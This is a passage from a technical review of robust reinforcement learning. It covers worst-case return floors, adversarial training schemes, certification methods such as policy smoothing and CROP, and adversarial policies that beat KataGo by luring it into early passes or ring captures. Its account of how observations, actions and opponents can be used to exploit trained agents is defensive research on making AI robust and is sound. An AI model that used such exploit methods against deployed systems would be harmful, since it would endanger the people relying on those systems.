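A robust MDP can cover some of these channels if the designer includes them in the family. Replacing an action has the same effect as changing the transitions and rewards of the action the agent chose, and moving the agent changes the transition that brought it there. Falsifying an observation is different because it leaves the environment alone and changes what the agent does. Suppose somebody swaps the signs at the fork where the delivery robot chooses its route, so the robot takes the short route when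 it means to take the long one. If the short route fails 20% of the time, the expected return is 4, which is below the floor of 4.7 even though both routes are within the limits of the family.

McMahan and colleagues show that even an approximately optimal defence is NP-hard to compute when the attacker can falsify the agent's observations. Without false observations, computing an optimal defence takes polynomial time if the agent sees the full state and the attacker wants only to lower the agent's return.

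False rewards don't affect what a fixed policy does unless it uses past rewards, as the budget-tracking policies for CVaR do. If the agent is still learning, it can learn a different policy from them, and the old policy's floor then no longer applies. The four channels don't include delays, but a delayed observation amounts to a false one that was true at an earlier step. The feasible sets depend only on the current step, so to cover delays the designer would have to add earlier observations to the state.

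Coordination over time is less of a problem for robust MDPs whose floors also hold against a switching adversary. In Ramani's model, the adversary can use the full history and see the agent's current action before it picks each disturbance distribution. The floor therefore covers any coordinated attack in which the distribution of each disturbance, given everything that has happened before, is in the set. Staying within the limits only on average isn't enough.

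For example, suppose a process gives a reward of 1 per step, continues after a single failure, and stops permanently after two failures in a row. If each step fails with probability at most 0.05 whatever happened before it, the floor with γ = 0.99 is 81.1. If an attacker instead causes a failure with probability 0.025 at each normal step and always follows it with another, failures make up about 4.9% of all steps, so an operator who monitored only the overall failure rate would see nothing wrong. But the expected return is only 29.5.

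Publishing the policy doesn't weaken the floor, which already allows for an adversary that knows the policy. But the robot's floor of 5.26 comes from randomising, and it falls to 4.60 if the adversary sees the random draw. An attacker that replaces actions always sees the draw, because it intercepts the action the agent has chosen.

The floor still holds if the attacker has a different aim but the same means, because it is already calculated for the most damaging choice those means allow. The attacker may still do harm that the return doesn't measure, such as steering the robot past a particular house.

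This protection disappears if the designer has planned around a particular aim. Suppose the designer believes the attacker only wants to block the short route. The best reply is then to always take the long route, which earns 5.48. If the attacker actually wants to hurt the robot, it disturbs the long route instead and the return falls to 4.7. McMahan and colleagues point out that an attacker could even lie about its methods to lure the victim into a policy that suits the attacker.

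### Two bounds on performance in the real environment

Two results from 2026 try to bound how well a policy does in an environment that differs from the one used to prepare it. One is Ramani's bound for a robust policy that operates where the disturbances follow a distribution μ′, different from the distribution μ that generated the samples. It uses costs instead of rewards. If the uncertainty set, of radius ε, contains μ, and the costs and the dynamics change smoothly enough with the state and the disturbance,

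(policy's cost) − (lowest possible cost) ≤ K[2ψ(ε) + β(μ′, μ)],

where both costs are for the environment with μ′. The function ψ converts the radius into the units of β, and for a Wasserstein set ψ(ε) is just ε. The mismatch β(μ′, μ) is the largest difference that swapping the two distributions can make to the average of any function whose maximum size and steepness add up to at most 1. It is never more than 2.

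Since more data doesn't reduce the mismatch, the designer needs a very tight limit on it from some other source. The multiplier K is at least the largest cost per step divided by (1 − γ)³. With γ = 0.99 and costs of up to 1 per step, K is at least a million, while no policy can cost more than 100 in total. So even with unlimited data, the bound is uninformative unless the mismatch is below 0.0001.

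This bound limits the gap between the policy and the best policy for the real environment. It isn't a floor on return either, because the best policy also does badly if every road is blocked. Ramani cites robotics research in which the agent explores the real environment and adjusts its policy there. This can bring the error below the mismatch under some assumptions about the transition probabilities, but such a reduction is generally impossible without further assumptions.

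*Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) makes a more ambitious claim for ADV-0, a method for training simulated cars against adversarial traffic. A generator trained on real driving logs proposes paths for another vehicle. ADV-0 estimates the car's return against each path, favours the paths with low returns in training, and updates the generator to produce more like them. In the idealised version, the adversary picks a path Y with probability proportional to

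prior(Y) × exp(−J(Y)/τ),

where the prior is the original traffic model, J(Y) is the car's return against Y, and the temperature τ controls how strongly the adversary favours damaging paths. The prior is there to keep the traffic plausible. If it gives a manoeuvre zero probability, the adversary never tries that manoeuvre, however dangerous it is.

The paper then combines a simulation lemma with Pinsker's inequality, which says that total-variation distance is at most √(KL/2). The result is

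real return ≥ return in adversarial traffic − (√2 γV/(1 − γ)) √KL,

where V is the largest possible return and KL is the average KL divergence of the adversarial traffic from the prior.

The penalty measures how far the adversary is from the prior, not how far either is from real traffic. The designer has to know how far the prior is from real traffic, but the proof assumes that the prior is a close approximation, so the bound in effect sets that distance to zero. If the distance were zero, the designer wouldn't need the bound, because a test drive in traffic drawn from the prior would estimate the real return directly.

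The paper also applies the bound to any traffic distribution within a certain distance of the prior, including those with rare dangerous events, but the proof doesn't support this. If the adversary is identical to the prior, the penalty is zero, so the bound implies that the car does at least as well in every nearby kind of traffic as it does under the prior. That is false whenever some nearby traffic is more dangerous. The bound needs a second penalty for the distance between the prior and the traffic in question. The paper acknowledges in an appendix that requiring real traffic to lie near the prior is "a strong assumption" and excludes kinds of events that the traffic model doesn't cover.

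The penalty is also very large. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, it exceeds 100, the highest possible return, once the KL divergence is above about 0.00005. The bound is therefore useless against an adversary that changes the traffic noticeably. The paper's companion "worst-case safety certificate" limits safety costs in the same way and relies on the same assumption.

The experiments are better evidence for ADV-0 than the bound is. Across five sets of simulated test scenarios, cars trained with it crashed 24% of the time on average, compared with 32% for cars trained only on replayed traffic. But these are measured averages, so they put no limit on what a new kind of attack could do.

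### Stopping when the training data gives no guidance

An agent that is allowed to stop can have a guarantee that holds however much the environment has changed. *Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) studies an agent that learns by imitating an expert. The agent has recordings of the expert's states and actions in a training environment, but only of the same expert's states in the test environment. Dashcam footage from a new city, for example, shows where the cars went but not how the drivers steered.

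The learner produces a policy and a rule for when to stop. The policy should rarely stop in the training environment. In the test environment, its expected cost until it stops should be at most slightly above the expert's cost over the same period. This excess is its regret. The transitions in the two environments may differ in any way.

No learner could have this guarantee without the option to stop. If the expert visits entirely different states in the test environment, even unlimited training data can't show what it would do there.

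For policies that don't randomise, the method works as follows:

1. Keep every candidate policy that matches all of the expert's recorded actions.
2. Choose one of them as the base policy, which the agent will follow.
3. Use the recordings from the test environment to select a small set of the others as validators.
4. Follow the base policy as long as every validator would take the same action, and stop at the first disagreement.

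The expert's policy is among the candidates left after step 1 if the original list included it. The agent does exactly what the expert would do until the base policy first departs from the expert's, so stopping by then is enough. The learner doesn't know which candidate is the expert, so the validators have to raise the alarm in time for nearly every candidate.

A small set can do this because of a symmetry. Suppose K validators and one further candidate, the challenger, are drawn independently from the same distribution. On any recording, each of the K + 1 has the same chance of being the first to disagree with the base policy, so the challenger is strictly first at most 1/(K + 1) of the time. The minimax theorem then gives a random way to choose validators that works against every challenger, including the expert. As in a robust MDP, the solution comes from a zero-sum game, but here the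 opponent picks a candidate for the expert's policy instead of an environment.

The theorem requires a large but not absurd amount of data. With a million candidate policies and 100,000 recordings from each environment, it gives 95% confidence that the agent stops in at most about 4% of training episodes and that its regret is at most about 22% of the largest possible cost of an episode. The number of steps in an episode matters only through its effect on that largest cost and on the number of candidates.

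The guarantee promises no particular return, so it is consistent with the argument that every floor needs an assumption. If an adversary sends both the agent and the expert to the worst state, they do equally badly and the agent's regret is zero. The agent may also stop at the first step of every episode in the test environment. Goel and colleagues can limit how often this happens only if the difference between the two environments is also limited.

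The regret also leaves out everything after the agent stops. This may not matter for a car that can pull over safely, but a drone can't stop in mid-air. Goel and colleagues also consider handing control to the expert when the agent stops, as a self-driving car might do with its human driver. They bound how much worse the whole episode can go than one the expert handled from the start. This rules out most cases where the agent gets into a hopeless position and only then asks for help, but it requires an expert who is ready to take over at any moment.

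The designer doesn't have to describe the change, but the method needs recordings from the test environment, so an expert must already have worked under that change. The guarantee doesn't cover an attack that begins after the recordings were made. It also doesn't cover an attacker who targets only automated cars, because recordings of human drivers then show an environment that the agent will never face.

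## Do policies trained against an adversary reach the equilibrium value?

The guarantees discussed so far apply to policies computed from a model, either exactly or to within a known error. Deep reinforcement learning, which trains a neural network policy by trial and error, usually has no such error bound. A designer can watch the network's return rise during training against an adversary, but rarely knows the robust value or the network's exploitability, which is how far its worst-case return falls short of that value.

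### Training the agent and the adversary in turn

The standard method comes from *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2017). In that paper, Pinto and colleagues treat modelling errors as extra forces on the system and train a second network to apply the forces that hurt the agent most. The adversary's reward is the negative of the agent's. Training then alternates:

1. Hold the adversary fixed and train the agent against it.
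2. Hold the agent fixed and train the adversary to lower the agent's return.
3. Repeat.

*Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Control of Fixed-Wing Aircraft under Model Uncertainty* (2025) applies the same scheme to small unmanned aircraft. It trains both networks with PPO, a common algorithm that improves a policy in small steps.

Suppose the delivery robot trains this way in the game where the adversary can disturb only one route, and each side trains until it has a best response to the other. If the adversary starts by disturbing the short route, the robot learns to take the long route and earns 5.48. The adversary then switches to disturbing the long route, which lowers the return to 4.7. The robot switches to the short route and earns 8.5, until the adversary disturbs that route again and lowers the return to 4. The robot then returns to the long route, and the cycle repeats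 forever. The robot always takes a single route, with a worst-case return of 4 or 4.7, and never finds the mixture that guarantees 5.26. Averaging its policies over the cycle hardly helps, because taking each route half the time has a worst-case return of 4.74.

Liu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Adversarial Policies*, use rock-paper-scissors to make the same point, arguing that training may fail to converge whether the players update in turn or at the same time. Most methods that followed the 2017 paper update both players with gradient steps, according to *Robust Reinforcement Learning as a Stackelberg Game via Adaptively-Regularized Adversarial Training* (2022).

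### What an attack can prove

Now suppose the robot trains only against attacks on the short route. It settles on the long route and records a return of 5.48. That can't be a floor, because no policy in this game has a worst-case return above 5.26, but a designer who hasn't solved the game can't know this. A new attack on the long route then lowers the return to 4.7, so the robot's exploitability is at least 0.56.

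Since R(π, P) ≥ W(π) for every environment P in the family, the return under any attack is an upper bound on the worst-case return, apart from sampling error. An attack that lowers the return tightens this bound. If a search finds no such attack, the upper bound stays the same, and the designer gains no lower bound because the search may have missed the most damaging attack. A lower bound needs a proof that covers every attack in the family.

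This also makes it hard to compare two agents by their returns under trained attacks. The agent with the higher return may be more robust, or its attacker may have been worse at finding weaknesses.

### How fast should the adversary learn?

To stop the cycling, Liu and colleagues make the adversary learn much faster than the agent. In the simplest version, the adversary finds a full best response, and the agent then takes one small step toward a higher return against that response.

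This works well for the delivery robot. Let x be its probability of taking the short route. The worst-case return rises by 3.8 per unit of x until x reaches 0.148, then falls by 1.48 per unit. With a step size of 0.01, each step raises x by 0.038 or lowers it by about 0.015. Starting from zero, x passes 0.148 on the fourth step, and the worst-case return never drops below 5.2 after that.

Liu and colleagues prove a general version of this result. The average worst-case return of the agent's policies comes within δ of the robust value after a number of steps polynomial in 1/δ and the size of the problem. In a less computationally demanding version, the adversary also takes only gradient steps, but the agent's learning rate must shrink in proportion to δ⁸ and the adversary's to δ⁴, so halving δ makes the agent's learning rate 256 times smaller.

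The proof assumes that each policy is a table with a separate probability for every state and action. In a neural network, changing one weight changes the actions in many states at once, so a step that helps in one state can hurt in others. Training can then stall at a policy that no small change improves, even though much better policies exist.

The number of steps also depends on a mismatch coefficient, which compares how often play reaches each state with how often episodes start there. A simulated walking robot starts every episode in nearly the same pose, so the coefficient is enormous or infinite and the theorem gives no useful guarantee. The guarantee applies to a policy drawn at random from all those produced during training, but designers usually keep the last one.

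Liu and colleagues tested the method on Kuhn poker, a toy card game small enough to calculate exploitability exactly. Training with exact best responses converged fastest and reached the lowest exploitability. They also tested it on RoboSumo, in which simulated robots wrestle. Exploitability can't be calculated exactly in that game, so they trained attackers against the finished policies. The attackers did worst against agents trained with a faster adversary, but these results are only lower bounds on exploitability, because stronger attacks may exist than the ones training found.

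Other researchers see a fast adversary as a problem. *Taming the Adversary* (2026) warns that if the adversary converges before the agent does, it applies overly aggressive disturbances and makes training unstable. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization*, show this with a simulated walker. The adversary keeps knocking the walker down, so most of the walker's experience comes from states in which it is slow, badly tilted and close to the ground, which teach it little about running. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which assumes that the agent can learn from every state that matters.

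### Weaker adversaries

Recent methods are designed to keep the adversary from overwhelming the agent. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula* (2023) varies how rational the adversary is during training. Training against an adversary that acts completely at random is ordinary reinforcement learning and produces a less robust policy.

*Taming the Adversary* changes the objective to the ratio of the accumulated cost to the accumulated squared size of the disturbances. The adversary then gains from a larger disturbance only if the cost grows faster than the square of the disturbance's size. If a designer could prove that this ratio never exceeds some number κ, the cost would be at most κ times the total squared disturbance. That limit would rise with the size of the disturbances, whereas a floor is one number for a whole family.

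The method of Wu and colleagues, called RACER, makes the adversary "risk-sensitive". The adversary's reward is

rₐ = −(rₚ + R(s)),

where rₚ is the agent's reward and R(s) is a measure of danger that grows, for example, as the walker's body gets too low. The adversary pays a penalty when the agent is already in trouble, so it learns to attack less in those states. (This differs from optimising CVaR, which changes the agent's objective.) RACER also penalises disagreement between the two networks that estimate each player's future reward.

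With the extra term, the game is no longer zero-sum, and its equilibrium no longer guarantees a floor. Suppose the delivery robot's adversary incurs a penalty of 1 for disturbing the long route. If the robot goes long, the adversary's loss is 5.48 when it disturbs the short route and 4.7 + 1 = 5.7 when it disturbs the long one. The adversary therefore keeps disturbing the short route, the robot keeps going long, and neither gains by changing. Training converges smoothly to a return of 5.48, but the policy's worst-case return is still 4.7.

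A weaker adversary can still be a good training aid. Wu and colleagues measured its effect in two ways. They averaged the return over a range of masses, frictions and similar settings with no adversary present, though an average can hide a very low return at one setting. They also froze each trained agent and trained an adversary against it.

On a running task in the second test, RACER's agents averaged 300 and agents from the 2017 method averaged 258. Each method had five training runs, with standard deviations of about 50, so the difference is only about 1.4 standard errors. On a task where a one-legged robot has to stand, RACER averaged 190 with a standard deviation of 191. Each of these results is an upper bound on worst-case return, because it comes from one trained attacker, although Wu and colleagues call them worst-case performance.

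### Populations of policies

Another way to avoid cycling is to keep old policies. A method called policy space response oracles (PSRO) stores a population of policies for each side:

1. Estimate the return for every pairing of an agent policy with an adversary policy, and put the results in a table.
2. Treat the table as a small game in which each side picks a policy, and find its equilibrium. This is the meta-game.
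3. Train a best response to each side's equilibrium mixture and add it to the other side's population.
4. Repeat until neither new policy improves on the mixture its side already has.

Suppose the delivery robot's population contains only the long route and the adversary's contains only an attack on the short route. The first round adds an attack on the long route, and the second adds the short route, which is the best response to that attack. The table now contains the whole game, so solving the meta-game gives the robot's 0.148 mixture and the value of 5.26. Neither side can improve, so the method stops.

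Liang, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Game-Theoretic Robust RL Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations*, apply PSRO to robust training and call the method GRAD. They prove that GRAD converges to an approximate equilibrium if episodes have a fixed maximum length and each player has finitely many actions. Every round before the last adds a new deterministic policy, and only finitely many exist, so the process must end. The proof also assumes that each trained response is within ε/4 of the best possible. If the two trained responses improve on the current mixtures by less than ε/2 in total, the true best responses would improve on those mixtures by less than ε in total.

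The experiments don't meet these conditions. The simulated robots have continuous actions, so there are infinitely many policies. Even a problem with 100 states and four actions has about 10⁶⁰ deterministic policies that depend only on the current state. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that PSRO can take exponentially long. They train the responses with PPO, which doesn't guarantee a response within ε/4 of the best. The table entries are also estimates from a limited number of episodes.

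Errors in the best responses make the population look closer to equilibrium than it is. If the delivery robot's adversary misses the attack on the long route in the first round, neither side appears able to improve. PSRO then stops and reports 5.48 for a policy whose worst-case return is 4.7.

GRAD still did well in tests on five simulated robots. Liang and colleagues trained new adversaries from scratch against each finished agent, which is a much better test than reusing the training adversaries. On the humanoid robot, GRAD's return under attacks on its actions was 17% higher than the other methods' return, and 40% higher when the attacks changed only gradually. Some of GRAD's advantage may come from longer training, though. It trained for 10 or 20 million steps, depending on the robot, while competing methods that alternate between training the agent and the adversary had 2 or 10 million.

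### Attacks that change gradually

Many robust training methods let the adversary choose a completely new disturbance at every step, such as a strong wind from the north-west followed immediately by one from the south-east. Liang and colleagues also study temporally coupled attacks, where the disturbance pₜ must satisfy

‖pₜ‖ ≤ ε and ‖pₜ₊₁ − pₜ‖ ≤ ε̄.

The first condition limits the disturbance's size, and the second limits how fast it changes. ε̄ is usually set to ε/5. Once ε̄ reaches 2ε, the second condition has no effect, because two disturbances of size at most ε can't differ by more than 2ε.

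As ε̄ grows, the adversary gets more options, so the true worst-case return can only fall or stay the same. But when Liang and colleagues trained attackers with different values of ε̄ against an agent from an earlier robust method, the agent's measured return rose as ε̄ increased. The less restricted attackers could have used the more damaging gradual attacks but didn't learn to. Liang and colleagues suggest that a tighter limit helps by narrowing the search. Tests with only unrestricted attackers would have overestimated the agent's worst-case return.

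That earlier method, WocaR-RL (Liang, Sun and colleagues, 2022, *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking*), estimates a policy's worst-case return without training an attacker. For each state, it finds the actions an attacker could cause by slightly changing the agent's observation, and it uses the lowest value among them in a Bellman backup. Solving the resulting equation exactly gives the true worst-case return under those attacks. But in practice a neural network learns the values from samples, so the result is an estimate, not a bound. The agents did well against the attacks in the 2022 tests, but they tended to fall to one side under the coupled attacks of 2023.

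### Beating a superhuman Go program

Go is a finite two-player zero-sum game, so it has an equilibrium. If the players draw colours at random, the equilibrium value is an even chance of winning, by symmetry. An opponent can attack only by making legal moves. But Go has about 10¹⁷² possible positions, far too many for anyone to compute a strong player's exploitability, so researchers can only look for opponents that beat that player.

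Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) did this in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* with KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learned by playing against itself and chooses moves with a neural network and a tree search. The amount of search is measured in visits per move.

The adversary trained on games against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. It could run KataGo's network to predict replies but had no access to its weights. The adversary started from a random network, so Wang and colleagues first matched it against early versions of KataGo and moved to stronger ones as it began to win.

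The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, after training with only 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that prevented these passes, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games against the patched program.

They trained another adversary against the patched version, and it found a different weakness. It got KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then captured the ring. KataGo's estimated chance of winning was typically 99% until shortly before the capture. Training the adversary took 14% of the compute used to train KataGo. At 4,096 visits per move, where KataGo is already much stronger than the best humans, the adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the unpatched version. At ten million visits, it won 72% of 50 games.

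If colours are assigned at random, a player that loses 97.3% of such games has an exploitability of at least 47 percentage points. Yet the adversary loses to human amateurs. A Go expert on the team learned the attack from the adversary's games and, without computer help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot.

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its self-play games from positions where the ring attack was under way. The original adversary soon won almost no games. But after further training, it won 47% of games against the new version at 4,096 visits, using a slightly different ring attack.

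### Three defences in 2024

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. The first was KataGo's own training on hand-made positions, which had continued since the first patch. The second was nine rounds of training in which KataGo learned to resist the latest adversary and the adversary then learned to beat the new KataGo. For the third, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its representation of the board from small regions, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. They then trained adversaries against each defended program.

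| Defence | KataGo-style program's visits per move | New adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-made positions (December 2023) | 512 | 91% |
| Hand-made positions (December 2023) | 4,096 | 65% |
| Hand-made positions (May 2024) | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

Each row gives the result of a different adversary. The 91% came from a new attack, in which KataGo gives away two stones and then cannot recapture because of the rule against repeating a position. The other adversaries all used variations of the ring attack.

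The nine-round defence resembles the alternating training of 2017, except that the defender kept training on games against earlier adversaries. The final defender beat all eight adversaries from the earlier rounds. But the adversary that won 81% of games at 512 visits was trained separately, with less than 5% of the defender's compute and no access to the intermediate versions.

The defences did make attacks harder. At 4,096 visits, the same adversary won only 4% of games. The 42% in the table doesn't prove that the defender falls short of the game's value of 50%, but it is a bad sign, because the ring attackers otherwise play weakly and the defender had already faced eight similar attacks.

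### Why self-play missed the weakness

Idealised forms of self-play provably converge to an equilibrium. In fictitious play, for example, each player repeatedly finds a best response to the average of the opponent's past strategies. KataGo's training only approximates this. The program plays against its current self, and its network learns to imitate the results of a limited tree search.

Whether a policy reaches the equilibrium value also depends on which positions arise in self-play. An equilibrium strategy needs good replies to every legal sequence of moves, including moves a strong player would never make. Suppose KataGo misjudges a type of position that appears in one self-play game in a million. Correcting the mistake can change the result of at most one game in a million, so self-play provides almost no training signal to correct it, but an adversary can steer every game towards that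 type of position.

At low skill levels, A may beat B and B beat C while C beats A, but a 2020 paper by Czarnecki and colleagues argued that such loops become rarer in games like Go as skill increases. The KataGo results include such a loop, in which the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats strong humans, and amateurs beat the adversary.

Another possible cause was the convolutional network, which might evaluate a group of stones by a local rule that fails for large rings. The vision transformer's losses are evidence against this. Tseng and colleagues think the likely cause is self-play, where a program faces only one opponent, which has the same strength and way of reasoning. They can't rule out a more general weakness of deep learning.

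They suggest trying PSRO or DeepNash, a method that approximates an equilibrium in the board game Stratego. Either might discover the ring attack during training and remove the weakness. But in the nine-round experiment, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them, and PSRO would need a new best response for each side in every round.

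## Can a floor be certified for a neural-network policy?

Attacks on a trained network give only upper bounds on its worst-case return, so establishing a floor requires a proof that covers every attack in the family. A certificate is such a proof for one policy. It doesn't require knowing the value of the game, and it holds whether or not the policy is optimal.

If a model lists every state, a planner can find a policy's worst case with the robust Bellman equation, and some model checkers do this for models with interval probabilities. A network that plays a video game from images has far too many possible observations to list. Researchers instead add random noise to the network's inputs, run it many times, and derive a floor from the returns.

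### Policy smoothing

Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, apply this idea to an attacker who falsifies the agent's observations. The attacker leaves the real state alone and adds a perturbation εₜ to the observation at step t. It can choose each perturbation after seeing everything that has happened so far, but has a fixed budget B for the whole episode:

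√(‖ε₁‖² + ‖ε₂‖² + …) ≤ B.

Here ‖εₜ‖ is the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the numbers in one observation. The method works as follows:

1. Add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every number in every observation before the network sees it.
2. Run this smoothed policy for many episodes without an attacker, and record the returns.
3. Pick a return threshold and compute a lower confidence limit p on the probability of reaching it.
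4. Lower p to allow for the attack. The certified probability is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ).
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for other thresholds, and combine the results into a floor on the expected return.

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. If p is 0.95, Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.645. With B = σ, the certified probability is Φ(0.645), or about 0.74. With B = 2σ, it is Φ(−0.355), or about 0.36.

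A one-step game shows where the formula comes from. The agent wins if the first number in its noisy observation is below a cutoff set 1.645σ above the true number, which happens 95% of the time. An attacker who adds B to that number reduces the margin to 1.645σ − B, so the agent wins with probability Φ(1.645 − B/σ). Kumar and colleagues prove that no attack within the budget can reduce a 95% chance of winning further than this in any environment.

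The hard part of the proof is handling an attacker that can react to the noise. Earlier smoothing results for image classifiers assume that the attacker picks its perturbation without seeing the noise. During an episode, the agent's actions can reveal the noise in earlier observations, which the attacker can use to plan its next perturbation. Kumar and colleagues show that the same formula still holds against this attacker.

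### From probabilities to an expected return

If returns are never negative, the expected return is the area under the curve that plots the probability of reaching each threshold. Suppose a smoothed policy can return 0, 50 or 100. It gets at least 50 with probability 0.95 and 100 with probability 0.80, so its expected return is 50 × 0.95 + 50 × 0.80 = 87.5. Applying the formula to both probabilities gives the floor on expected return under attack.

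| B/σ | Probability of at least 50 | Probability of 100 | Floor on expected return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 87.5 |
| 1 | 0.74 | 0.44 | 58.9 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.12 | 24.2 |
| 3 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 5.2 |

In practice, these probabilities are estimated from a sample, and the confidence limits must hold at every threshold at once. With 10,000 episodes, a standard inequality implies with 95% confidence that the whole true curve lies within 0.0136 of the observed one. A policy that succeeded in all 10,000 episodes gets a lower limit of p = 0.986, which gives a certified success probability of 0.58 at B/σ = 2. If success is the only outcome that matters, an exact binomial limit gives p = 0.9997 and a certified probability of 0.92 from the same data.

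### A budget for the whole episode

An attacker who spreads B evenly over T steps can change each observation by only B/√T. In a version of the Atari game Pong that ends after one goal, an episode takes about 100 steps and each observation has 84 × 84 pixels. If B = σ, spreading the budget evenly over every pixel of every frame changes each pixel by only σ/840.

The problem gets worse in longer episodes. An attacker who can change every observation by an amount e has a total budget of B = e√T over T steps. To keep B/σ at 1 over 10,000 steps, the noise added to each number in an observation must have a standard deviation of 100e. Few policies could still act sensibly with that much noise.

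Kumar and colleagues certified smoothed agents in the one-goal version of Pong, where the agent earned 1 for scoring and 0 otherwise. They used 10,000 episodes and a 95% confidence level. The certified average was higher than the average that an undefended agent actually scored under an attack with the same budget. In a full game, which ends when one side has 21 goals, the certified average was no longer higher.

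The formula allows for environments where one false observation ruins all later rewards, but in Pong, losing a point has little effect on the next one. A full game has at least 21 rounds, so an attacker with a fixed budget per round has a total budget at least √21, or about 4.6, times as large as in a single round. The agent can't tolerate any more noise in a full game than in a single round, so σ can't be raised to compensate. If B/σ rises from 0.5 to 2.3, the certified probability of an outcome with p = 0.95 falls from 0.87 to 0.26.

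### Certifying single actions

Policy smoothing lets the attack change some actions and bounds the effect on the return. Wu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *CROP*, also certify the actions themselves, for networks that estimate a value for each action and choose the highest. CROP averages each action's value over noisy copies of the observation, then rescales the averages so that 0 is the lowest possible value and 1 the highest. If the best action scores q₁ and the runner-up q₂, the attacker can't change the agent's choice with any perturbation smaller than

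r = (σ/2)[Φ⁻¹(q₁) − Φ⁻¹(q₂)].

With scores of 0.8 and 0.6 and σ = 0.1, r is about 0.029. Increasing σ raises the first factor but also brings the averaged values closer together, so too much noise reduces r.

r guarantees only that the attacker can't change the agent's choice, which may still be bad. In a deterministic environment, though, an attacker who can't change any action can't change the return. If larger perturbations can change some actions, CROP follows every sequence of actions that the attack could cause and takes the lowest return. This gives a floor on the return of a single episode, not just on an average. But if the attacker can switch between two actions at each of 20 steps, there may be about a million sequences to check.

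In 2021, Wu and colleagues applied this search to policies from several training methods. On the Atari game Freeway, the highest floors came from RadialRL, which trains a network to reduce an upper bound on the loss under attack. For some policies, the floor equalled the return under an actual attack over a wide range of perturbation sizes, so the worst-case return was known exactly. On Pong, the search gave floors above zero only for small perturbations.

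CROP also includes bounds based on noisy episodes, with the perturbation at each step limited to ε, for a total budget of B = ε√H over H steps. The bound on the mean return subtracts about 0.8 × (range of returns) × B/σ from the return without an attack. For the policy in the table, this gives a floor of 7.7 at B/σ = 1, compared with 58.9 from policy smoothing.

Wu and colleagues prefer a bound on the median. At B/σ = 1, the median return under attack is at least the 16th percentile of the returns without an attack, which is 50 for the same policy. This bound is much more informative than 7.7, but it doesn't limit how low the return can fall in the worse half of episodes.

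### Bounding the mean directly

*ReCePS* (Mu, Marcolino and colleagues, 2023) bounds the mean return without splitting it into thresholds. It uses convex optimisation to find the lowest mean return among all distributions over episodes within a certain distance of the one without an attack. With total-variation distance, the attack can move at most 2Φ(B/2σ) − 1 of the probability, or 0.383 at B/σ = 1. Moving this much from a return of 100 to 0 lowers the mean in the example from 87.5 to 49.2, which is the floor.

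For L2 attacks, another measure of distance gives tighter bounds. Tests on Cartpole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, and on Freeway used 10,000 episodes and 99% confidence. The reported floors were higher than those from policy smoothing at large budgets, especially on Freeway.

This improvement may not be real. If the exact distribution of returns without an attack is known, no valid method can use only that distribution and B/σ to get a higher floor than policy smoothing does. This is because there is a game in which an attack can reach the policy-smoothing bound at every threshold at once: the return depends only on the first number of the first observation, and falls as that number rises. Any improvement must therefore come from how the methods treat a finite sample.

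One possible source is the lowest return. The optimisation in ReCePS uses constraints based on the returns of sampled episodes, so it appears to treat the lowest return in the sample as the lowest possible. But an outcome that never occurs in 10,000 episodes can still have a probability of 0.0003. At B/σ = 3, an attack could raise that probability to about 0.33.

Mu and colleagues also certify a floor against attacks with an L1 budget, which limits the sum of the absolute changes. Since the L1 norm is never smaller than the L2 norm, policy smoothing already covers these attacks with the same B. In the example, policy smoothing gives a floor of 58.9, compared with 49.2 from their total-variation method. Their certificate for attacks on actions is more useful. It applies to an agent that sometimes takes a different action at random, and it covers an attacker who can replace a limited number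 of the agent's actions.

### Training for a higher floor

More recent work tries to train policies with better certificates. Wang, Moore and colleagues (2025), in *CAMP in the Odyssey*, point out that certified returns fall rapidly to zero as the budget grows. Their method, CAMP, trains a network to widen the gap between its values for the best and second-best actions, which makes its choices harder to change. Widening the gap during ordinary training inflates the values, so a second network learns them in the usual way and the main network imitates its choices. They report certified expected returns up to twice those of earlier methods. CAMP works only for agents with discrete actions.

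Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, certify a score that gives more weight to bad episodes:

(1/β) log E[exp(β × return)], with β below zero.

This score is never higher than the mean return, so a floor on the score is also a floor on the mean. The tests used Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft landing, with σ = 0.05 and budgets between 0 and 1. Training with a risk-averse objective generally raised the floor, even the floor on the ordinary mean. The floor rose as the training β went from −0.3 to −0.7, then fell at −0.8.

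A machine-replacement problem suggests why. A risk-averse policy repairs the machine at an earlier stage of wear, so a false reading is less likely to change its decision. A policy that is too risk-averse repairs the machine too often.

However, most of the budgets in the Lunar Lander test are very large compared with the noise. At a budget of 0.2, B/σ is 4 and the total-variation limit that Li and colleagues use for L1 attacks is 0.954, so the certificate allows for an attack that turns 95% of episodes into the worst one possible. At larger budgets, the floor depends almost entirely on the worst returns, which risk-averse training is meant to improve.

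Their proof assumes that the attacker perturbs only the first observation, but the policy-smoothing theorem implies the same total-variation limit for an attack spread over the whole episode.

### What the certificate covers

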